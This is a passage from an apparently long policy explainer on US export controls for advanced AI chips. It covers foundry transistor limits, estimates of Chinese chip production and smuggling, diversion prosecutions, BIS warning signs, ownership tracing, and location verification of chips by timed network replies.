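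- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved firm.** One of 24 packagers that BIS has vetted gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so one of Huawei's 665-square-millimetre dies would count as about 60 billion, twice the limit. On the process Nvidia uses for Rubin, a die reaches the limit at 134 square millimetres. BIS chose these measures because the foundry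 knows its own process and can confirm the transistor count with the packager, but usually has to rely on the customer for a chip's speed.

The rule also requires foundries to tell BIS every quarter who their authorised designers are, which controlled or presumed-controlled chips they bought and how many. Foundries also submit a vetting form that covers, for example, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. BIS gave foundries this duty because only a few can make such chips, while many companies design them.

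A Chinese intermediary ordering Huawei's dies could not have used any of the three routes. But a shell company could still pass the transistor test by ordering chips about half the size, and its owners could then use more of them.

The November 2026 rule was aimed at this kind of order. The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) describes the change in most detail in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Neither packaging route is now open to designers located in, or with their ultimate parent in, a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the first route. Morrison Foerster also says the change narrows the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

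Suppose a small Malaysian firm designs a car chip with 5 billion transistors. Before November, its foundry could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it. The foundry can no longer ship the chip on that basis. The firm cannot become authorised because Malaysia is in neither of the eligible country groups, so it must get approval from BIS or have the foundry apply for a licence. 이 expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, since small designers had relied on these routes.

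The amendment makes it harder to use a front company in Southeast Asia, but enforcing it also depends on information that front companies are set up to hide. A foundry can check a transistor count within minutes, but to approve a small designer, BIS has to establish who owns it and whether it is likely to divert chips. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025, eight months after the original rule, that Huawei was still using shell companies to have network switches and a data-centre processor made at TSMC. If they were right, better screening of customers matters at least as much as the transistor limit.

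### How many AI chips China makes

The value of most of these controls, like that of the chip limits, depends on how many chips China can make without foreign help.

Analysts usually estimate production by working out two limits and taking the lower one:

Chips from processor dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the 910C, with 80 dies on each wafer and two dies in each chip, a 30% yield would give enough dies for about 2.9 million chips a year, and a 50% yield enough for 4.8 million. SMIC does not publish its yield, so the limit set by die production is very uncertain. The limit set by HBM supply is lower and easier to estimate. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They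 thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited HBM.

Other estimates start elsewhere. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier
- 240,000 units of the Ascend 950DT with Chinese HBM
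- 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled HBM

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report based on people who knew the company's plans. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given |
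| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI give the two estimates for 2026 that are furthest apart, but both think Chinese HBM is enough for roughly a quarter of a million chips. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is five times higher because it includes chips with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading models, and because it assumes Huawei still had foreign HBM for about a third of the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported a matching figure as Huawei's own expectation.

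Production estimates are also easy to confuse because some count dies and others count chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips requires about 3 million dies, because each of those chips contains two.

The BIS figure for 2025 is the hardest to explain. The office, which is responsible for the controls, gave Congress a figure of 200,000, which Patel and colleagues called "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's later estimate is four times as high. Outside analysts worked from teardowns, company accounts and trade data, but BIS has not published its method. Leaving out the dies from TSMC or assuming a pessimistic yield would have made its estimate far too low.

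Chip counts also overstate Huawei's position. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's share is higher when measured by memory bandwidth, at up to about 8% of Nvidia's total, assuming every Nvidia chip has only the 8 terabytes per second of a Blackwell. Huawei's less mature software probably reduces the performance customers get from its chips.

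BIS has approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. If most of them are H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, shipping them all would add about as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

Cambricon, another Chinese maker and a competitor of Huawei, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Both firms need SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM, so adding their targets together would probably count some of the same capacity twice.

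### Machines, parts and servicing

China's future chip output depends on its chipmaking machines. ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon make lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. A ban on new machines doesn't affect the ones already in China, but those machines need spare parts, software and visits from the maker's engineers. A ban on servicing could reduce current production, at least until Chinese firms learned to do the work themselves.

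To apply such controls, an office has to know which machines each plant has and what the plant makes. According to Patel and colleagues, suppliers could still ship ASML's NXT:1980 to some SMIC sites, although this DUV machine can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Upgrades after delivery may also make a permitted machine as good as a restricted one. In January 2025 BIS added controls on parts, software and know-how that improve DUV machines' resolution or their alignment of successive layers.

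BIS has sometimes lacked the production data to set these limits correctly. In 2022 it defined advanced memory chips by a nominal size of 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it replaced this with figures for cell area and density taken from an industry roadmap. The roadmap described a theoretical model, but real factories were making 18-nanometre memory with larger cells, so some of the plants BIS wanted to cover fell outside the definition. BIS corrected the figures about six weeks later.

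Some foreign-owned factories in China had standing permission from BIS to receive US equipment: those of Samsung and SK Hynix, Intel's former plant in Dalian and TSMC's plant in Nanjing. BIS later withdrew this permission, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* describes. The factories then needed licences, and BIS can see from the applications what a plant is buying.

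US equipment controls work poorly if Japan and the Netherlands do not adopt them too. The US usually exempts firms from both countries because they have their own export controls. But Patel and colleagues found that matching controls often come six months later or never, and Chinese buyers use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Several Japanese suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Huawei bought almost no equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest customer. It has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

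An allied government has little reason to act first, because its companies would lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes this point in support of a bill that would push all allied governments to act at about the same time.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip firms by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would extend its foreign-direct product rules to cover their companies' machines. The limits on the named firms would also cover servicing and technical support, and the government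 could waive the deadline on national security grounds, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor.

A countrywide ban needs less information than the current approach, because officials would no longer have to find out whether a particular plant makes advanced chips before refusing it a DUV machine. The rules for named firms would still depend on ownership data, because they cover all subsidiaries and affiliates, and Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's plants.

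Europe's main objection is to how Washington would impose the controls. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and that the Dutch government called the MATCH Act an unacceptable extension of US jurisdiction. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. JP Morgan expects the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, which suggests that ASML could keep or replace some of its sales to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

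A larger loss would also give China more reason to develop its own machines, an argument Reinsch and Junusova make about design software. The risk is probably smaller for lithography, where China is further behind, but it grows the longer the ban has to last. Supporters of the bill can answer that China is already spending heavily on developing these machines and would keep doing so without it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and in July the bill's supporters arranged to include it in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until 2027. That evening, negotiators from the two chambers published a joint defence bill that included it and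 two other bills on chip exports, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). The negotiators may have changed some of the April terms. As of 9 December, the joint bill was before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

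## Tracing sold chips and estimating diversion

Limits on China's chip production matter less if Chinese firms can get Nvidia chips through buyers in other countries. To find such diversion, an export-control office has to trace the chips through several firms, each of which has records of only part of the route.

### From the server maker to the data centre

Most AI chips reach their users inside servers, often eight to a server. If the Malaysian cloud company from the earlier example gets its 10,000 chips this way, it receives 1,250 servers. The order might travel as follows:

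1. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell. Each chip module has a serial number, and the server maker records which modules went into which server.
2. The server maker sells the servers to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to the cloud company. Each sale produces an invoice, but usually only the buyer and the seller have a copy.
3. A freight forwarder ships the servers. The customs entries give a description, a tariff code, a value and a consignee (the party due to receive the goods), but normally no serial numbers.
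4. A bank or leasing firm may pay for the servers and own them until the cloud company has repaid it. Its loan file usually lists the machines and where they should be.
5. The cloud company rents space in another firm's data centre. The contract states how much electricity it may draw, but the building's owner may never learn what is in the racks.
6. When a chip fails, the cloud company files a warranty claim with the serial number, and the maker learns who has the chip.

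The record of who holds a chip often ends at resale. A distributor that sells from stock may not know the final user, and the server maker may know only the distributor. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) said a primary problem was that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips should be. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that firms notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. A smuggler would not file an honest notice, but the last honest notice would show BIS which company should still have the chips.

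Customs entries are unreliable for tracing chips when shippers misdescribe the goods. In June 2026, Malaysian officers found AI chips worth about $13 million inside 72 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork described the shipment as ordinary computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Chinese sellers told reporters of cruder methods, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

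Offices could probably make more use of warranty claims. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to file any, so a lack of claims on a large order can be a sign of diversion. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, an honest buyer of 10,000 chips would have about 500 failures a year. If a buyer that size filed no claims, an office would have reason to ask why, though some buyers keep spares or pay someone else for repairs.

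Lenders also have a reason to ask where the servers are. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) notes that the EAR's ban on dealing in illegally exported goods covers financing them, and that BIS warned banks about this in October 2024.

Chips are sometimes diverted through the buyer even when every record is in order. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with diverting servers worth at least $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, the servers went to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers moved most of them to China.

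An indictment on 8 December added a Chinese electronics executive who prosecutors say was working for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). He allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors also allege that the group used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones were gone (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). If they are right, the invoices recorded real sales of real machines, and the buyer lied only about its purpose.

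### The warning signs of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs to help sellers spot such buyers. The table combines the two signs about buying history. The innocent explanations in the last column are illustrations added here, because BIS does not discuss any.

| Warning sign | Record to check | Possible innocent explanation |
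|---|---|---|
| The customer received no AI chips before October 2022, or far more since | Sales history, date of incorporation | ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and demand rose everywhere |
| The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use | Delivery address, business licence | A founder works from home and has not yet rented a site |
| The firm has little presence online, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | Business licence, older versions of the site | The firm is new |
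| The installation address or the ultimate parent's headquarters is unknown | Data-centre contract, ownership registers | The buyer is still choosing a data centre |
| The consignee is a bank, mail centre, freight forwarder or similar business | Purchase contract, customs entry | The consignee is receiving the goods for the real buyer |
| The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | The lists, the lease | Hundreds of firms share the building |
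| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Company register, site visit | Small firms often register at their lawyer's address |
| The purchaser is in a country that requires a licence | The licence | The seller has one |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Power contract, floor plan | The building is unfinished |
| A cloud company cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Customer contracts | Its customers come through resellers |

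The buying-history sign is weak by itself. Most cloud companies founded during the AI boom would show it, so an office that investigated every case would spend its time on honest firms. It is more useful alongside other signs, for instance when a company founded in 2023 also shares an address with a listed party and cannot name its data centre.

BIS also recommends seven steps to sellers, especially for new customers outside a group of close US partners. The seller should check when the firm was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer that the chips fall under the EAR and obtain a signed statement about the end user and end use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. Sites able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers deserve extra scrutiny. BIS calls it good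 practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor.

These steps are advice, but a seller who skips them takes a legal risk because the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed expects BIS to use the guidance as a basis for future cases.

### A power check on 10,000 chips

The sign about power, cooling and space is among the most useful, because a front company can rent a proper office and improve its website more easily than it can obtain several megawatts of electricity.

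The check needs two assumptions. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and electrical losses add about 30%. If the Malaysian company's data-centre contract gives it 5 megawatts in total, the calculation is:

1. 10,000 chips ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers.
2. 1,250 × 10 kilowatts = 12.5 megawatts for the servers.
3. 12.5 × 1.3 = about 16 megawatts with cooling and losses.
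4. The contract leaves 5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.85 megawatts for servers, enough for about 384 of them, or 3,072 chips.

Nearly 7,000 chips would have no electricity. Under more generous assumptions of 8 kilowatts a server and 10% for cooling and losses, the site could run about 4,500 chips, still less than half the order.

The seller should also ask about racks. With four servers in each, the order needs 313 racks, and the building must remove 40 kilowatts of heat from each rack. Data centres for ordinary business computing can often remove only about 10 kilowatts per rack. At such a site, each server would need its own rack, so the order would need 1,250 racks.

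A shortfall may have an innocent cause, such as a second site or a building still under construction, and the buyer should be able to document either. A site that passes may still be a front, or the buyer could be showing the same free capacity to several suppliers, so the seller should ask the data centre how much power it has promised and to whom. Electricity bills from the following months are better evidence, because replica servers would use hardly any power.

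The 10-megawatt mark is now too high to be the only trigger for a closer look. It corresponds to about 8,000 H100s, while the November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit at the equivalent of 758 H100s, which need less than 1 megawatt.

### Finding the ultimate parent

A data centre with plenty of power can still belong to a Chinese company. To find out who owns it, an official starts with the buyer's entry in the national company register, which usually lists directors and shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the official looks it up in the register of the country where it is incorporated, and repeats this step until reaching a person, a government or a firm with no majority owner.

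The official then has to find out where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, which may not be where it is registered. Alibaba, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou. Annual reports, managers' places of work and the addresses on loan documents can help.

Some registers omit the real owners or list a nominee who holds the shares for someone else. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced the ownership of Megaspeed and could conclude only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. An office can go further than outside researchers by asking banks, tax authorities or intelligence agencies. It can also withhold the licence until the buyer proves who owns it.

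BIS introduced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the EAR, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. An exporter could then argue that a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, no longer needed a licence.

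The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) rejected that reading on 31 May. On 17 June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) answered an exporter's remaining question by confirming that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Most sales are of such products, so the guidance would otherwise have missed them.

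Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has exempted companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, if they meet reporting requirements. This gives buyers a reason to falsely claim an American parent, so officials should check such claims as carefully as denials of Chinese ownership.

### The suspended affiliates rule

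BIS lists firms on the Entity List by name, and for most of the list's history a subsidiary under another name did not automatically face the same limits. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extends the limits to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

Kharon, which sells data on business risks, explains how to add up the stakes. If one listed firm owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%, the total is 50% and the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, although the listed firms' combined share of D is only 25% (half of 50%). The calculation starts again at each level, so officials cannot multiply the percentages down the chain.

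The rule counts only ownership, so a listed firm that controls a company without owning half of it does not bring that company under the rule. BIS still treats a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer must find out how much, or get a licence before proceeding if it cannot. This shifts the burden of unclear ownership records from BIS to the exporter and the buyer.

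The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as a result of trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, using an unlisted subsidiary as a front for its listed parent probably still breaks the rules, but BIS has to show that the subsidiary was a front, whereas the affiliates rule would require it to show only the shareholding.

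The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because a Chinese firm's subsidiary needs a licence for the chips anyway. But it leaves a gap for joint ventures. If two listed Chinese firms each own 25% of a company and a Japanese investor owns the rest, the company may have no Chinese ultimate parent, yet the affiliates rule would cover it if it were in force.

### How CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024

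No government has published a count of smuggled AI chips. The best-known estimate, from CNAS in June 2025, is that smugglers moved about 140,000 to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median estimate of their share of the training capacity China acquired that year is about 10%, with a range of 1% to 40%.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts that buy large lots directly from server makers or chip designers and re-export part of them. The model multiplies uncertain quantities, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. It repeats the calculation many times with random values for each quantity, which produces a range of estimates.

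The number of cloud-company fronts and the size of their orders are probably the weakest assumptions. A successful front looks like an ordinary customer, so nobody can count the fronts, and a few large ones can change the total. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors describe a single intermediary whose purchases over about two years came to some 80,000 chips, if Epoch AI's conversion from dollars is right. That is more than half of CNAS's central figure for 2024.

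CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This fits the central estimate, but CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers may have advertised the same servers, or servers they did not yet have.

The top of CNAS's range may not be an upper limit, given the think tank's earlier estimates. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, perhaps a few thousand. It expected a determined effort to bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Its central estimate for 2024 was well above even the larger of these figures.

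### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips diverted to China through the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of all China's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the same unit. Both divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s.

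| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation.

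Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its figure. For the first, it collected publicly alleged diversions, discounted them for false or overstated claims, and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which gave 700,000. The combined figure gives more weight to the first estimate.

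The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI took both its sales per seller and its 2024 seller count from CNAS. All three also rely on much the same press reports.

The least certain input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100,000 chips in known cases, the true total would be 125,000 at a rate of 80% and 1 million at a rate of 10%.

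Trade statistics can be used to check for diversion without relying on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than the exporter does. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

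Diversion may not explain the whole gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them, so a Malaysian-made server that went through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips.

Searches for individual shipments find far less diversion. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are a minimum. They show that diversion happens but are of little use for estimating its scale.

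### What prosecutors have shown

The criminal cases are better documented than the estimates, but most are still unproven.

| Case | Alleged amount | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | $2.5 billion of servers | Indictments of March and December 2026 |
| Three men in Singapore | Servers in transactions worth $390 million | Fraud charges, February 2025 |
| California company owner | Over $300 million of servers | Arrest |
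| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the California arrest. The other amounts come from Choudhury, CNAS and Epoch AI.

The share of the $2.5 billion in servers that reached China is uncertain. The March indictment gave a specific figure only for servers sent there in April and May 2025, worth $510 million. It also said that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers did.

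Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, given the December indictment. Its known cases total 282,000 H100-equivalents, and 89% of these come from Supermicro and Megaspeed. It counted the two separately because they seemed to involve different companies and suppliers, but prosecutors now say that some of the Supermicro orders were for Megaspeed. In the extreme case of a complete overlap, the known cases would fall to about 171,000. The final estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, because Epoch AI had already discounted the Megaspeed chips and also bases the estimate partly on its count of sellers.

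An export-control office could measure the detection rate, which Epoch AI guessed. Its investigators would collect serial numbers from chips on sale in China, and server makers would look up who first bought each one. If 50 out of 200 chips came from buyers already under investigation, the detection rate would be around 25%. The sample would not be random, since careful sellers hide serial numbers, but the office could also investigate the first buyers of the other 150 chips.

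## Checking where chips are after delivery

By the time investigators find a smuggled chip on sale in China, its first buyer may have closed down. An export-control office could learn of the diversion sooner by checking whether chips are still at their approved sites, which is called location verification. The checks differ mainly in cost and in how much the office has to trust the chips' owner.

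### Inspections and owners' reports

A visit to the data centre requires the least trust, and the inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 125 of the Malaysian cloud company's 1,250 servers have gone to China. If the inspector picks 30 servers at random from the company's list, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is missing. Small losses are harder to find. If only 12 servers were missing, the inspector would have to pick about 275 for a 95% chance of including one of them.

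These odds apply only if the inspector chooses the servers and can tell a real one from a copy. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say replicas fooled US inspectors, so a label on the outside of a server proves little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because advance warning gives the owner time to prepare.

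Site visits are effective but labour-intensive, and are best kept for high-risk exports, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). BIS could send its own staff, require exporters to make visits as a condition of the licence, or rely on independent auditors, although it does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

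Some cheaper checks leave more of the work to the owner:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory report | The owner lists its chips and certifies that it still has them | A dishonest owner can simply lie |
| Video inspection | An inspector directs a tour of the site over a video link | The owner can stage the tour or fake the video with AI |
| Mail-in check | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | The chips are out of use meanwhile, and their arrival does not show where the owner keeps the rest |

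Inventory reports from some firms deserve more trust than those from others. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad has staff on site and would risk losing much more than one shipment if it lied. A reseller founded last year may have no staff on site and little to lose.

### Timing a chip's reply

The check that has attracted most attention needs no visit. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. The steps are:

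1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new.
4. The server converts the time between message and reply into a maximum distance.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so:

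Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from one of the 10,000 chips after 8 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most 8 × 200 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away. A cautious office would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, because part of the route might not be fibre. That raises the limit to 1,200 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and the Chinese mainland is further, so the chip can't be in either place. At the vacuum speed, any reply within 12 milliseconds would rule out both.

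The reply time gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, not an estimate of the actual distance. Messages take indirect cable routes and wait in network equipment, and the chip needs time to sign, so the chip looks further away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves very little. The server can send many messages and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough.

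The distance calculated from a chip's reply time depends on the assumed signal speed. The online essay *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which a reply within 6 milliseconds places the chip less than 100 kilometres away. The example assumes a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times that of light in fibre. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, a chip 600 kilometres away could reply just as quickly. Typical network speeds are useful for estimating where an honest owner's chip is, but an office trying to catch smugglers should assume the fastest speed that physics allows.

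Timing checks work best for chips far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1 millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. Signing the reply could alone take longer than that. The office would need to put a server in or next to the data centre, or send inspectors.

GPS is much more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Engineers have also proposed having systems in the same place check that their neighbours are still there, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This would show that the systems are together but not where they are, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes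 Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

### What timing misses

Timing checks, like physical counts, cannot show who is using a chip, and they work only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar points out that they give limited information while chips are being shipped or stored, when many diversions happen. A chip sold to a front company might never be connected at its approved site. Its failure to respond would be a reason to investigate, but the chip could also be offline because construction is delayed or because it is being kept as a spare.

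The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

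### Why an office also needs a registry

A timed signal can show that a chip is within 1,200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. To decide whether that is a problem, the office has to know where the chip should be. For example, if the Malaysian company had legally sold 2,000 of its chips to a firm in Thailand, a reply from one of those chips in Malaysia would be suspicious.

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner, approved site and perhaps its user. The notices that CNAS proposed for every export and change of ownership would be one way to fill it. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also recommended combining timed signals with a central registry.

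A registry alone would be vulnerable to false entries, because much of its information would come from the firms it is meant to check. But even a false entry puts the owner's claim on record. If the Malaysian company registers all 10,000 chips at one address and 3,000 of them never reply, investigators know which chips to ask about.

### The CSET study

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged the methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They rated physical inspections and timed signals, which they call ping-based location verification, as the most feasible. They found timed signals more robust than other ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory tools, mail-in checks and video.

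The criteria help explain why CSET wants both methods. An inspector can verify far more about a suspicious site than a server can, but can't return every day. A server can repeat its check at almost no cost, and one that checks 10,000 chips can check 100,000 without ten times the staff. CSET therefore finds timed signals more cost-effective than inspections, and expects the advantage to grow as companies install more chips. In its preferred design, a central system of timed signals produces leads and inspectors follow them up.

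The study also divides up the duties:

- **Knowing where each chip should be.** One body should do this for each chip and report when the chip is somewhere else, even after several resales. It could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.
- **Running the servers.** A third party certified by BIS should operate the landmark servers and those that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.
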